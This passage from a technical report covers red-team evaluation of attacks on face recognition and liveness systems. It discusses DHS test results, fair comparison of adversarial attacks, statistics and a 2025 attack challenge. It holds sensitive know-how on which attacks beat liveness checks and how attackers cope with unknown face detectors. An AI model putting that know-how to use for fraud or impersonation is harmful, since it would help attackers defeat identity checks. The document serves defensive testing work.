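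Retraining the PAD model on coloured pictures gave some protection. When the researchers optimised the colour again, the retrained model still accepted 85% of photos, but finding the new colour took more than 33,000 queries. The defence therefore did more to increase the first attacker's work than to stop the attack.

Ordinary lighting can also affect PAD. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), from the contractor SAIC and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), tested commercial PAD systems in low light and with automatic image capture. Performance fell significantly under some of these conditions. If the systems accepted more attacks in low light, an attacker could gain an advantage just by switching off a lamp.

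### What industry workers considered threatening

Cao and colleagues also surveyed people in industry about which attacks they considered most threatening. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered each $20 for up to half an hour. The respondents lived in the United States, China or Australia. Most were engineers who worked on algorithms or testing, and their fields included face recognition, self-driving cars and healthcare.

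The respondents first saw examples of attacks, with short descriptions and success rates. Some attacks made changes too small for people to notice, while others used visible means such as patches, colours or light. Respondents then judged which attacks were more harmful and which were easier to carry out, and rated how noticeable each one was from 1 to 10. Next, they answered a question about what makes an attack threatening. Finally, they rated each attack from 1 to 5 on how little professional knowledge it takes, how easy it is to learn and how easy it is to carry out.

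Of the respondents, 78% considered the visible attacks more harmful and 98% considered them easier to carry out. AdvColor received the highest ratings for all three kinds of ease. All respondents agreed that low equipment cost matters when judging a threat, but only 24% chose the simplicity of the technical principle. Half reported that customers had already complained about attacks. The paper's main text describes the attacks in those complaints as visible, but its appendix refers only to adversarial attacks.

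The survey supports the claim that ease matters to practitioners, but it is weak evidence about actual harm. Respondents rated only how easy each attack was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a higher rating as a greater threat. An attack that is easy but rarely works could therefore rank as the greatest threat. The researchers had also invented one of the attacks themselves, and respondents probably overestimated it if they saw its 88% success rate but not the commercial results.

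The number of respondents is unclear. The text gives 40, but the breakdowns by age, employer and job each add up to 50. The percentages also fit 50 better, since 98% of 50 is 49 people, while 98% of 40 is 39.2. All respondents described themselves as at least partly familiar with adversarial attacks. The researchers found this reassuring, but the task paid $20, which gave people a reason to claim familiarity.

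Three of the seven authors work for Ping An Technology, part of a Chinese financial group that uses face recognition. Their experience may have helped them see which attacks matter in practice. Their employer also benefits if academics study the attacks that trouble it most.

### When someone is watching

The survey's result contradicts the common research assumption that a good attack is one people can't notice. Cao and colleagues argue convincingly that being noticeable matters little at an unattended door, where nobody would see the coloured light. But many systems have a guard or reviewer, who would probably stop a person holding a sheet of paper under a coloured lamp.

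The ISO/IEC draft on injection attacks lists five kinds of remote identity check. One is fully automatic. In another, a person reviews only the attempts with low scores, so an attack with a high score never reaches a human. In the other three, a person sees every attempt, either in a live video call or in a review within 72 hours. The draft notes that if a human operator is used properly, an attack has to be realistic enough to fool both the person and the software.

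Researchers usually call an attack imperceptible if the altered picture differs very little from the original. A realistic attack doesn't have to meet that standard, because a guard has no original to compare it with and may not notice a large pattern that looks like an ordinary pair of glasses. If a guard is present, it therefore makes more sense to test whether an attack looks ordinary than to require that every pixel stay almost the same.

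CEN includes supervision in its scores. An attack gets no extra points if nobody is watching, and 3 in the exploitation phase if a trained operator checks quickly from a distance. If a guard stands close by and checks thoroughly, evaluators can declare the attack "not practical". AdvColor would therefore score 8 at an unattended door and 11 with a remote operator, and would probably be impractical beside an attentive guard.

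However, the draft adds 3 points to an attack's difficulty for a remote operator regardless of how noticeable the attack is, even though an operator might overlook patterned glasses and immediately recognise a paper photo. It adds the same 3 points when an attack takes most of a day instead of less than an hour. A red team can better judge how noticeable its attacks are by showing recordings of them, mixed with genuine attempts, to the reviewers.

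More than half of Cao and colleagues' respondents, including all the managers, also warned against underestimating attacks that change images imperceptibly. An attacker who can alter image files directly doesn't need a lamp or a printed photo, and a reviewer may not notice the changes.

### The US government's tests of identity checks

An operator who wants to rank attacks by expected loss also needs success rates for real products. DHS measured some of these rates in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), held in 2025 at the Maryland Test Facility. The rally had separate tracks for matching selfies to identity documents, validating the documents, and detecting presentation attacks.

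Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on six active and 12 passive PAD systems. An active system requires an action from the user or the device, such as a turn of the head, while a passive one analyses the images without requiring any action. DHS set a minimum threshold and a more demanding goal for each measure.

Eight of the 12 passive systems met the BPCER threshold, but only one met the APCER threshold, so most were convenient for genuine users but accepted too many attacks. Three of the six active systems met the APCER threshold, and two met the BPCER threshold. The table shows three of the best systems, with the expected number of errors from 100,000 genuine users and 1,000 attacks like those in the test.

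| System | Type | APCER | BPCER | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 17 | Under 500 |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | About 6% | 0 | About 6,000 |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 33 | 4,800 |

Identy.io's system missed the 5% threshold for BPCER by one percentage point. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that it was the only one of these three with an APCER of 0%, the best result of all 18.

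The choice between the Paravision and Identy.io systems depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Identy.io's would stop 17 more attacks but reject at least 5,500 more genuine users, so it would be the better choice only if a successful attack harmed the owner at least 320 to 350 times as much as wrongly rejecting a user. That might be true for a bank that opens large credit lines, but probably not for a shop that checks customers' ages.

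Genuine users also lose time. Idemia's system took 23 seconds on average for a whole transaction. Paravision's software ran for 2.3 seconds, but that figure doesn't include everything the user has to do. Paravision also reports that DHS found higher error rates among older users for some active systems, so the owner may be rejecting older customers much more often than the average suggests.

Testers often sort presentation attacks into levels A, B and C by the time, skill and equipment they need, with simple printed photos at level A and elaborate custom-made masks at level C. A system's owner needs a separate APCER for each level, because a single rate doesn't show how much effort the successful attacks took. If all of a system's 17 accepted attacks were at level A, almost any fraudster could repeat them, but most would look for an easier target if all 17 were at level C.

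DHS had run a similar programme before the rally, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). Paravision (2025) reports that the programme's PAD track covered images, videos and masks, and that Paravision's own system had the lowest combined error rate. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* warns that anonymous entries make such results harder to use. Vendors can choose to reveal which entry was theirs only if it did well, so a buyer may not be able to find out how a particular product did.

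The rally's other tracks covered attacks that PAD can't stop. In the matching track, DHS tested systems from 16 vendors with 1,632 volunteers. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that five vendors met all goals, while Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* claims that only one did. Both could be right if Paravision also counts a separate goal for look-alikes. Someone who resembles the victim needs no mask or software, so this may be the easiest attack for the few people who can use it.

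Results in the document track were much worse. Of seven systems, one met the security target and a different one met the usability target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Like a false enrolment, a forged document with the fraudster's own photograph defeats even a perfect liveness check. If a bank combines an excellent liveness check with a weak document check, fraudsters may therefore stop buying masks and start buying forged documents.

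## What must be held equal in a fair comparison

To decide which attack to defend against first, a bank has to compare attacks, and the result depends on what the testers hold equal. Machine-learning researchers usually compare attacks that change the image by the same amount. Biometric security specialists compare attacks that enter the system at the same point, and security evaluators compare attacks that take the same effort.

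The table gives invented success rates for three ways to impersonate a customer: faint noise over the whole picture, patterned glasses and a printed photo.

| What the testers hold equal | Faint noise | Patterned glasses | Printed photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change (no pixel may change by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels) | 60% | 4% | Not allowed |
| Point of entry (the camera) | 1% | 35% | 5% |
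| Effort (one day, no expertise) | 0% | 0% | 5% |

A fair comparison must put the same limits on every attack, because the limits affect which attack does best. Suppose the attacks are faint noise added to a digital image, glasses printed with a computed pattern, and a photo of the target shown to the camera. If each pixel may change only slightly, the noise does best because it can use every pixel, while the glasses lose the strong colours they depend on. If the attack must pass through a camera, the noise fails because it is too faint for the camera to capture. If the attacker is a beginner with one day, only the photo is possible, because a beginner can't compute the noise or the glasses pattern in that time.

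### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Testers who equalise the size of the change still have to choose how to measure it. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared noise spread evenly over the picture with noise concentrated on the face. Both attacks had the same average limit of 16 brightness levels per pixel, and concentrating the noise raised the dodging success rate from 60.1% to 92.9%. But the concentrated attack could change some pixels by up to 32 levels. If the testers had capped every pixel at 16, any change allowed in the concentrated attack would also have been allowed in the even one, so concentrating the noise would probably not have helped.

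Measures of image quality can disagree too. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) describes an attack that uses an image generator to make realistic pictures that match a chosen victim. The paper compares six attacks on three measures of image quality, and a different attack does best on each. TIP-IM, an older attack, changes individual pixels least, Adv-TGD best preserves the structure of the picture, and Adv-Diffusion makes pictures that are statistically closest to real photographs.

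A limit on pixel changes makes little sense for an attack that adds make-up or alters a hairstyle. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) calls it unfair to compare size-limited attacks with unrestricted ones and leaves out the unrestricted ones, but a red team can't leave them out if fraudsters use both kinds.

One solution is to measure how well people recognise the edited faces. In *StyleAT* (2026), 181 participants compared faces before and after two kinds of edit. They were right about 85% of the time with unaltered pairs, 65% and 70% for the two edits at their weakest settings, and 33% and 47% at their strongest. A tester could choose a setting for each edit so that people do equally well on both. This is especially useful for dodging, because a network that fails to recognise someone has hardly made a mistake if people can't recognise them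 either.

Testers can also match attacks by success rate and compare how visible their changes are. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) does this for general image classifiers, with nine attack variants at limits from 2 to 32 levels.

The stage at which a picture enters the system can also change how attacks rank. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the alignment test from the first section on four dodging attacks.

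| Dodging attack | Straight into the network | After detection and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |

TIP-IM does better after alignment because its inventors optimised it on aligned faces. It overtakes MI-FGSM even though its limit was 12 levels and the others' was 16. When the researchers gave TIP-IM the same limit and number of steps as the others, alignment still helped it and hurt MI-FGSM. However, TIP-IM still did more computing, because it considers ten candidate identities at each step.

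Equalising effort can have an even larger effect. One impersonation attack in the first section's table succeeded 96.3% of the time with 4,000 queries. Kim and colleagues found that with only 100 queries, this attack and two similar ones would succeed about 1% of the time, even at a fairly lenient FMR of 1 in 10,000. Their own attack, which reached 92.8% against Amazon's strictest setting, was designed for 100 queries. With only 20, it would rarely succeed at that setting, because its success rate rises sharply only after about 50.

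A red team should probably start by using the same point of entry for every attack it compares, because someone who can reach only the camera can't inject files. Next, it should allow each attack the same effort, matched to what a likely attacker would put in. A limit on pixel changes matters only if a person or software would notice a larger change.

### Controls that every comparison needs

Some people are easier to impersonate than others, so each attack should be tested on the same pairs of attacker and victim. Otherwise an attack can score higher just because its victims were easier to impersonate.

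Each system's threshold should give the same false match rate (FMR), and testers should measure that rate on photographs processed the same way as the attack pictures. Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published impersonation attacks, AMT-GAN and DiffAM, with thresholds copied from earlier papers. When they switched to thresholds that gave an FMR of 1%, AMT-GAN's success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's fell from 31.6% to 14.7%.

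The threshold also depends on how many photographs of each person the system stores. If matching any one of them is enough, an impostor has several chances to be accepted, so the threshold must be higher to keep the same FMR. On one network, the threshold for an FMR of 1% rose from 0.228 with one stored photograph to 0.322 with nine.

Attacks should have the same access to the target and receive the same feedback. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that some newer attacks had more access than the older ones they were said to beat. In one case, giving the older attack surrogate models was enough to overturn the claim.

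A query allowance should cover every query. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that counting steps isn't enough, because some attacks query the model twice per step and others restart or adjust their settings along the way. Their benchmark stops each attack when it has used its allowance and keeps the best picture found, even if it isn't the last. For attacks computed on surrogate models, Suya and colleagues prefer equal running time, because the number of steps doesn't matter to a real attacker with a deadline.

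Equal tuning effort is harder to arrange, because researchers have a reason to spend longer tuning their own attack than its rivals. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. Implementations of the same attack could give very different results, so a rival attack may do poorly because of how it was coded.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings. MI-FGSM, from 2018, succeeded 38.3% of the time on average. Some later variations on it did worse, such as AI-FGTM (36.3%) and VA-I-FGSM (32.3%). However, common settings aren't quite the same as equal tuning, because ten steps may suit one attack and be too few for another. A red team could instead tune each attack for the same number of hours on a practice set of faces, then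 test it once on new faces.

Testers should also report each cell separately. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest change that fooled each of 15 face-recognition networks. The table shows the median change for two of these networks under one white-box attack, in brightness levels averaged over the picture.

| Network | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.59 | 0.66 |
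| ResNet50 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

ResNet50 withstands larger changes on average, so a combined score would make it look more robust. But it's the easier of the two models to fool by impersonation, which is the attack that matters for a door lock.

Under this attack, impersonation took a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, although Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is generally harder. The thresholds may be part of the reason. The team chose the threshold that gave each network its best overall accuracy, so the false match rates could differ. ResNet50's threshold is lenient, at a cosine similarity of only about 0.19. An impersonator who starts near 0 has to gain 0.19, while a dodger whose photographs normally score 0.7 has to lose about 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the impersonator would have further to go than the dodger.

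### Why a curve is better than one point

Many papers report the success rate at a single limit on the size of the alteration, such as 8 or 16 brightness levels. Yang and colleagues plotted the success rate against the size of the alteration, a fuller measure that they adapted from image classification for face recognition.

To draw the curve, a tester finds the smallest alteration that works for each pair of faces. The tester raises the limit until the attack succeeds, then narrows down the gap between the last failure and the first success by repeatedly trying the midpoint. The success rate at any limit ε is then

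ASR(ε) = (number of pairs with dᵢ ≤ ε) / N,

where dᵢ is the smallest alteration that works for pair i, and N is the number of pairs.

Suppose two attacks need the following alterations on five pairs.

| Attack | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

At a limit of 5, attack A succeeds on 60% of the pairs and attack B on none. At a limit of 10, A still succeeds on 60%, but B succeeds on all of them. A test at either limit alone would give a clear winner but miss the reversal in ranking, which is visible only on a curve of success rate against the limit.

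A result at a single limit can also misrepresent the effect of a test condition. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran MI-FGSM at six limits and measured how many percentage points its success rate fell when the pictures went through detection and alignment.

| Limit (of 255 levels) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without alignment | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
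| Loss with alignment (points) | 2.7 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 5.2 |

Testing only at limits of 8 or 32 would hide most of alignment's effect on the success rate. At 8, few attacks succeed to begin with, so the rate can't fall much. At 32, most pictures are so far past the threshold that a small change in score doesn't affect the result. Similarity scores changed by a comparable amount at every limit, between 0.028 and 0.037 on average. The team therefore recommends reporting the change in score, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

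Cinà and colleagues developed the curve into a ranking method for attacks on image classifiers. They plot the share of images that the model still classifies correctly as the alteration grows, so a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. They then compare each attack with an ideal one that always uses the smallest alteration found by any attack in the test:

optimality = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the ideal attack),

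where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the limit at which the ideal attack always succeeds.

In the example with five pairs, assume the system makes no errors without an attack, so ρ is 1. The ideal attack always succeeds at a limit of 10. The areas up to that limit are 5.8 for A, 8.0 for B and 5.6 for the ideal attack, which gives A a score of 0.95 and B a score of 0.45. Yet an attacker whose limit is 10 should choose B. Like other composite scores, the area discards information, so a red team that knows the attacker's limit should read the curve at that limit.

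A real attacker can try more than one attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) extends the method to groups of attacks that share one query allowance, and studies how best to divide the queries among them.

### The clean baseline

An attack's curve can start above zero, and its starting point is called the clean baseline. For impersonation, this is the share of test pairs that the system falsely matches with no alteration. For dodging, it is the share of the attacker's own unaltered photographs that the system fails to match. *FACESEC* counted these failures as successes in its dodging tests.

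Ahmadieh and Karimian report how often impersonation pairs match without an attack. They paired 1,000 photographs of different people with five targets and used thresholds with a nominal false match rate (FMR) of 1%, so about ten pairs should have matched. On the CelebA-HQ photograph collection, 136 pairs matched with the MobileFace network and eight with FaceNet.

Suppose a new attack on the same pairs succeeds 30% of the time against MobileFace and 24% of the time against FaceNet.

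| Network | Raw success | Clean baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | 30.0% | 13.6% | 16.4 points |
| FaceNet | 24.0% | 0.8% | 23.2 points |

MobileFace looks more vulnerable on the raw figures, but the attack adds more successes on FaceNet. Correcting for successes that occur without the attack matters less when the attack is strong. Adv-TGD succeeded 96.2% of the time on MobileFace and 63.4% on FaceNet. The correction lowers these rates to 82.6 and 62.6 percentage points, so MobileFace still looks more vulnerable.

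Subtracting the baseline doesn't correct for a threshold that is too lenient, because such a threshold also makes the attack easier on pairs that didn't already match. Ahmadieh and Karimian followed the configuration of three earlier papers, at least two of which used the copied thresholds that Parlayıcı and colleagues criticise. This may explain part of the 13.6%. Testers should correct the threshold first and then measure the clean baseline again. They can also report the success rate among only the pairs that didn't match without an attack, since any match among those pairs is due to the attack.

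### How much a small test can establish

A success rate from a small test needs a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted 300 pairs of different people to Face++, a commercial service, at a threshold with a documented FMR of 0.1%. Five pairs matched, or about 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 3.8%. This is enough to show that the FMR on these photographs was above 0.1%, but not whether it was closer to 1% or 3%.

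If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 150 attempts, this chance is 5% when p is about 2%, so an attack that fails all 150 times could still have a true success rate of about 2%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a team would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show that a rate is below 0.1%.

The rule assumes independent attempts, which red teams rarely have. Suppose ten people each try a pair of glasses 15 times and never succeed. A person whose face doesn't suit the attack will probably fail every time, so the later attempts add little information. If success depended entirely on the wearer, the test would contain only ten independent results, and the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

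For cases in between, statisticians often use the approximation

effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of attempts per person and r is the correlation between attempts by the same person. With r at 0.5, the 150 attempts are worth only about 19, and the upper limit is about 15%. Recruiting more people would therefore help much more than asking the same ten to try again.

The same problem arises when one photograph appears in many pairs. Parlayıcı and colleagues set their thresholds with 124,750 pairs, but count the 500 photographs in those pairs as their sample. Ahmadieh and Karimian's 1,000 pairs share five targets. If one target resembled half of the 200 people paired with it, it alone would account for 100 of MobileFace's 136 clean matches.

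One way to allow for such dependence is to draw people at random from the test group, with replacement, and recalculate the difference between two attacks. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. This doesn't work when an attack has no successes, because every new draw will also have none.

Testing both attacks on the same pairs makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 independent pairs and attack B on 50. If A succeeds on every pair that B does and on ten more, equally good attacks would produce such a one-sided result only about 0.2% of the time. If A alone succeeds on 30 pairs and B alone on 20, equally good attacks would produce a gap this large about 20% of the time. This method, called McNemar's test, uses only the pairs on which exactly one attack succeeds, so a team has to keep the result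 for each pair as well as the totals.

A team that tests many cells will also find some attacks that look better only by chance. In 90 comparisons between equally good attacks, about four or five would pass the usual 5% test for a real difference, so the team should repeat its most striking results with new people.

### A comparison table to fill in

A red team can use one copy of this table for each cell and each system. Where the second column contains "yes", the entries for the two attacks should match.

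| Record | Must match? | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, attacker's access and point of entry | Yes | | |
| System, version and active checks (such as PAD) | Yes | | |
| Face pairs, with numbers of attackers and victims | Yes | | |
| Threshold and measured FMR | Yes | | |
| Tries per pair and queries allowed | Yes | | |
| Limit on the alteration and how the team measured it | Yes | | |
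| Hours of tuning and computing | Yes | | |
| Form of the attack (such as glasses or a mask) | No | | |
| Clean baseline (successes / attempts) | Yes | | |
| Success with the attack (successes / attempts) | No | | |
| Excess over the clean baseline, in points | No | | |
| 95% interval, allowing for repeated attempts | No | | |
| Pairs on which only this attack succeeded | No | | |
| Success at half and at twice the alteration limit | No | | |

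## Does a ranking of attacks hold from one algorithm to another?

A red team that fills in the comparison table for one product learns which attack works best on that product. Its next client may use another algorithm, and a vendor may replace its recognition network in an update. If the ranking carries over, the team can start with the attacks that worked best last time instead of testing every attack again.

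### The 2025 Adversarial Attack Challenge

Running the same attacks against several systems can show whether a ranking holds from one algorithm to another. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a competition that did this at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). The Portuguese company Youverse organised it with the University of Coimbra. Teams entered recognition systems meant to keep working under attack in the resilience track, and software that labels a picture as clean or attacked in the detection track.

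The organisers computed the black-box attacks on a surrogate, an openly available ArcFace network that was not part of the evaluation. For training, they gave the teams clean photographs from two public collections and copies altered with ten attacks. For the final test, they used a private set of good-quality photographs, similar to those in visa applications. They made 44,000 dodging images from these photographs with four attacks, and 220,000 impersonation images with two of the four.

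The most-significant-bit attack changes the bits that most affect a pixel's brightness. Changing the top bit of an eight-bit value shifts it by 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the damage is easy to see. Grid occlusion draws black lines over the face. PI-FGSM adds computed noise in small patches, and SI-FGSM computes its noise over several scaled-down copies of the picture. Only the two FGSM attacks need a surrogate model.

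The table gives the attack success rates for the four entries in the resilience track. The last row gives each entry's equal error rate (EER) without an attack. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are equal.

| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | Gradient Ascent-1 | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, most significant bit | 81.75% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
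| Dodging, grid occlusion | 71.09% | 73.15% | 72.95% | 53.83% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.63% | 27.57% | 30.52% | 41.15% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.00% | 20.81% | 21.90% | 41.30% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84% | 13.87% | 14.07% | 46.82% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10% | 10.86% | 11.18% | 47.08% |
| No attack (EER) | 4.11% | 12.90% | 13.11% | 39.24% |

The order of the attacks hardly changes from one system to another. The most-significant-bit attack is the best way to dodge all four systems, and grid occlusion comes second. PI-FGSM beats SI-FGSM on three systems and loses by 0.15 percentage points on the fourth, SaeidUCC's. That is about 16 of the 11,000 images per attack, a difference that could easily be chance.

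The order of the systems changes much more from one attack to another. Team-Roma's entry resists the most-significant-bit attack and SI-FGSM best, Gradient Ascent-0 resists PI-FGSM best, and SaeidUCC's entry resists grid occlusion best. Few buyers would want SaeidUCC's entry, however, since it has an error rate of 39% without any attack.

The stable order of the attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers didn't equalise how much each one damaged the image. Black lines and large brightness changes destroy much more of a face than faint noise does, so they would probably work better on most systems. Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) reports that these attacks consistently defeated biometric systems. But the systems were competition entries, and a quality check or a human might well have noticed the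 damaged pictures.

Adding an attack detector could reverse the order, even if the recognition network stayed the same. In the detection track, the best entries recognised the most-significant-bit attack almost perfectly, but all of them had trouble with grid occlusion. A detector might, for example, catch 99% of most-significant-bit attacks and 60% of grid occlusions. If it worked independently of Team-Roma's recognition system, the success rate would fall from 81.75% to about 0.8% for the most-significant-bit attack and from 71.09% to about 28% for grid occlusion.

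### Two claims about the results

Tremoço and colleagues say that they tested the entries on unseen attacks, but PI-FGSM is on both the training and test lists, and elsewhere they count only three unseen attacks. A red team interested in new attacks should therefore leave out the PI-FGSM results. It's hard to say how much the training examples helped, because PI-FGSM still beat SI-FGSM on three of the four systems but may be the stronger attack.

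The training data also complicate the comparison between systems. Team-Roma used a FaceNet model already trained on CASIA-WebFace, a large collection of face photographs, although according to the paper's abstract all the models were trained only on the data provided. The earlier training may explain part of Team-Roma's low error rate without an attack.

The other claim is that dodging was more damaging than impersonation for all teams. The organisers compared average scores, but the dodging average includes the most-significant-bit attack and grid occlusion, which they did not use for impersonation. A fair comparison uses the same method for both goals. With either PI-FGSM or SI-FGSM, dodging still succeeds about twice as often as impersonation against every entry except SaeidUCC's. Against that entry, impersonation succeeds more often, by 46.82% to 41.15% with PI-FGSM and by 47.08% to 41.30%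 with SI-FGSM.

SaeidUCC's results may be weak evidence about the attacks, because its error rate on clean images is so high. If the organisers used the threshold for its EER, PI-FGSM added only about 2 points to the errors that help a dodger and 8 to those that help an impersonator. The organisers don't state the threshold, so the comparison between dodging and impersonation is uncertain for the other entries too.

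### What a composite score hides

The organisers ranked the resilience entries by a robustness score,

(1 − EER) × (1 − ASR),

where the EER is measured under attack. Team-Roma won with an EER of 25.93% and an ASR of 30.84%:

(1 − 0.2593) × (1 − 0.3084) = 0.7407 × 0.6916 ≈ 0.5123.

Its scores ranged from 0.14 for the most-significant-bit attack to 0.90 for impersonation with SI-FGSM. It had the best score in only three of the six rows of attacks. An owner who mainly feared PI-FGSM would have done better with Gradient Ascent-0, which came second overall.

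Very different systems can also receive the same score. A system with an EER of 5% and an ASR of 46% would score 0.513, the same as the winner, although attackers would succeed 1.5 times as often. A system that decided at random would have an EER and an ASR of 50% and score 0.25. SaeidUCC's entry scored slightly less than that, at 0.2393.

The overall figures are also hard to interpret. The winner's overall EER is higher than its EER under any single attack, the highest of which is 24.17%. Perhaps the organisers pooled dodging and impersonation images, so that both kinds of error rose at once. A plain average of the winner's six success rates is 38.9%, and an average weighted by the number of images is about 19.5%. Neither matches the reported overall figure of 30.84%, so readers can't tell how much each attack counted towards it.

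In the detection track, the organisers ranked the entries on four measures and added up the ranks. BioLab-1 and Team-Roma's entry tied with 12 points, although BioLab-1 missed 0.16% of attacks and rejected 17% of clean pictures, while Team-Roma's entry missed 8.7% and rejected 0.43%. SaeidUCC's entry ranked first on BPCER, the share of clean pictures rejected, because it labelled every picture as clean.

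### Rankings on different networks

The challenge compared only four attacks. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters* (2024) tests nine on seven networks. All nine add noise of at most 10 brightness levels and use MobileFace as their surrogate. Each target's threshold is set to give an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The table shows five of the attacks on the three targets that were not specially trained to resist attacks.

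| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |
| DI | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| SIA | 15.7% | 96.8% | 26.7% |
| BPFA | 15.8% | 95.5% | 17.8% |
| FIM | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |

Of the nine attacks, DPA came first, DI second and FIM last on all seven networks. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs, the same attack did better on every network. Success rates, however, differed widely between networks. DI succeeded 97.3% of the time on IRSE50 but 18.4% on IR152.

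This is good, though qualified, evidence that a ranking of similar attacks can hold when the network changes. DPA is the paper's own attack and trains extra surrogates, so it may rank first partly because of that extra effort. The other four targets are versions of familiar networks, including MobileFace, that had been hardened against attacks, so the seven targets aren't independent.

Rankings are less stable when the attacks are more varied. Ahmadieh and Karimian compare 11 impersonation attacks, including noise, make-up and faces from image generators, on four networks. On one collection of photographs, FFHQ, 39 of the 55 pairs of attacks (71%) keep the same order on all four networks. The figure for the noise attacks was 86%, even though they were tested on seven networks, which gives more chances for disagreement.

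The noise attack TIP-IM is in six of the 16 pairs that change order. It comes fifth on FaceNet and last on MobileFace. Ahmadieh and Karimian's own attack comes first on three networks but scores lower than DiffAIM on FaceNet, 63.4% to 68.2%. Subtracting the clean baseline wouldn't change these rankings, because it lowers every attack's score on a given network by the same amount.

### The same network with another face detector

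A ranking can change even if the recognition network stays the same. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, used one ArcFace network both to compute dodging attacks and to test them. They varied only the preprocessing, using seven face detectors and four ways of resizing the picture. The detectors draw different boxes around a face, so the crop that the network receives depends on the detector.

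LowKey, MIM and TIP-IM were tested on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. All three succeeded almost every time when the attacker and the system used the same detector. When the detectors differed, LowKey's success rate fell the most, from 100% to 22%. The table gives one example with different detectors. Similarity is the average cosine between the attacked picture and its original, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

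| Attack | Similarity, both use Dlib | Success, both use Dlib | Success, system uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | −0.62 | 100% | 23% |
| MIM | −0.22 | 100% | 32% |
| TIP-IM | 0.08 | 100% | 56% |

LowKey drops from the strongest attack when the detectors match to the weakest when they differ. Across all 42 combinations of different detectors, TIP-IM has the highest success rate in 34 and ties for first in six. TIP-IM had an advantage because it could change each pixel by up to 12 levels, compared with 8 for the other attacks. But the larger limit can't easily explain the reversal, because it should also have helped TIP-IM when the detectors matched.

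When the attacker and the system use different face detectors, the attack's success also depends on which detector each one uses. LowKey succeeds 96% of the time when the attacker uses MTCNN and the system uses Dlib, but only 53% of the time when the two are swapped. A red team that describes two detectors as compatible therefore has to say which one the attacker used.

Croft and colleagues found that the resizing method hardly mattered, which is mostly right except for MIM with the simplest method, which copies the nearest pixel. The attacked pictures kept a similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 to the originals, so the attack barely worked, even when the system used the same resizing method. This was apparently because of how the attacker computed the noise.

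An attacker can prepare for unknown detectors by optimising over several crops and sizes. When the attacker used MTCNN and the system used OpenCV, this raised LowKey from 66% to 90%, MIM from 69% to 89% and TIP-IM from 84% to 90%. The gap between the best and worst attacks fell from 18 points to 1, so the original ranking in this case mainly reflected how well each attack worked when the crop changed.

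The thresholds in this study allow an FMR of 5%, which is lenient for a security system. At a stricter threshold, the success rates would be higher and the drops might be smaller.

### Transfer as a ratio

*StyleAT* measures how much of an attack's strength survives a change of network. For an attack computed on network i, the transfer ratio is

Tᵢ = the average of ASRᵢⱼ / ASRᵢᵢ over all other networks j,

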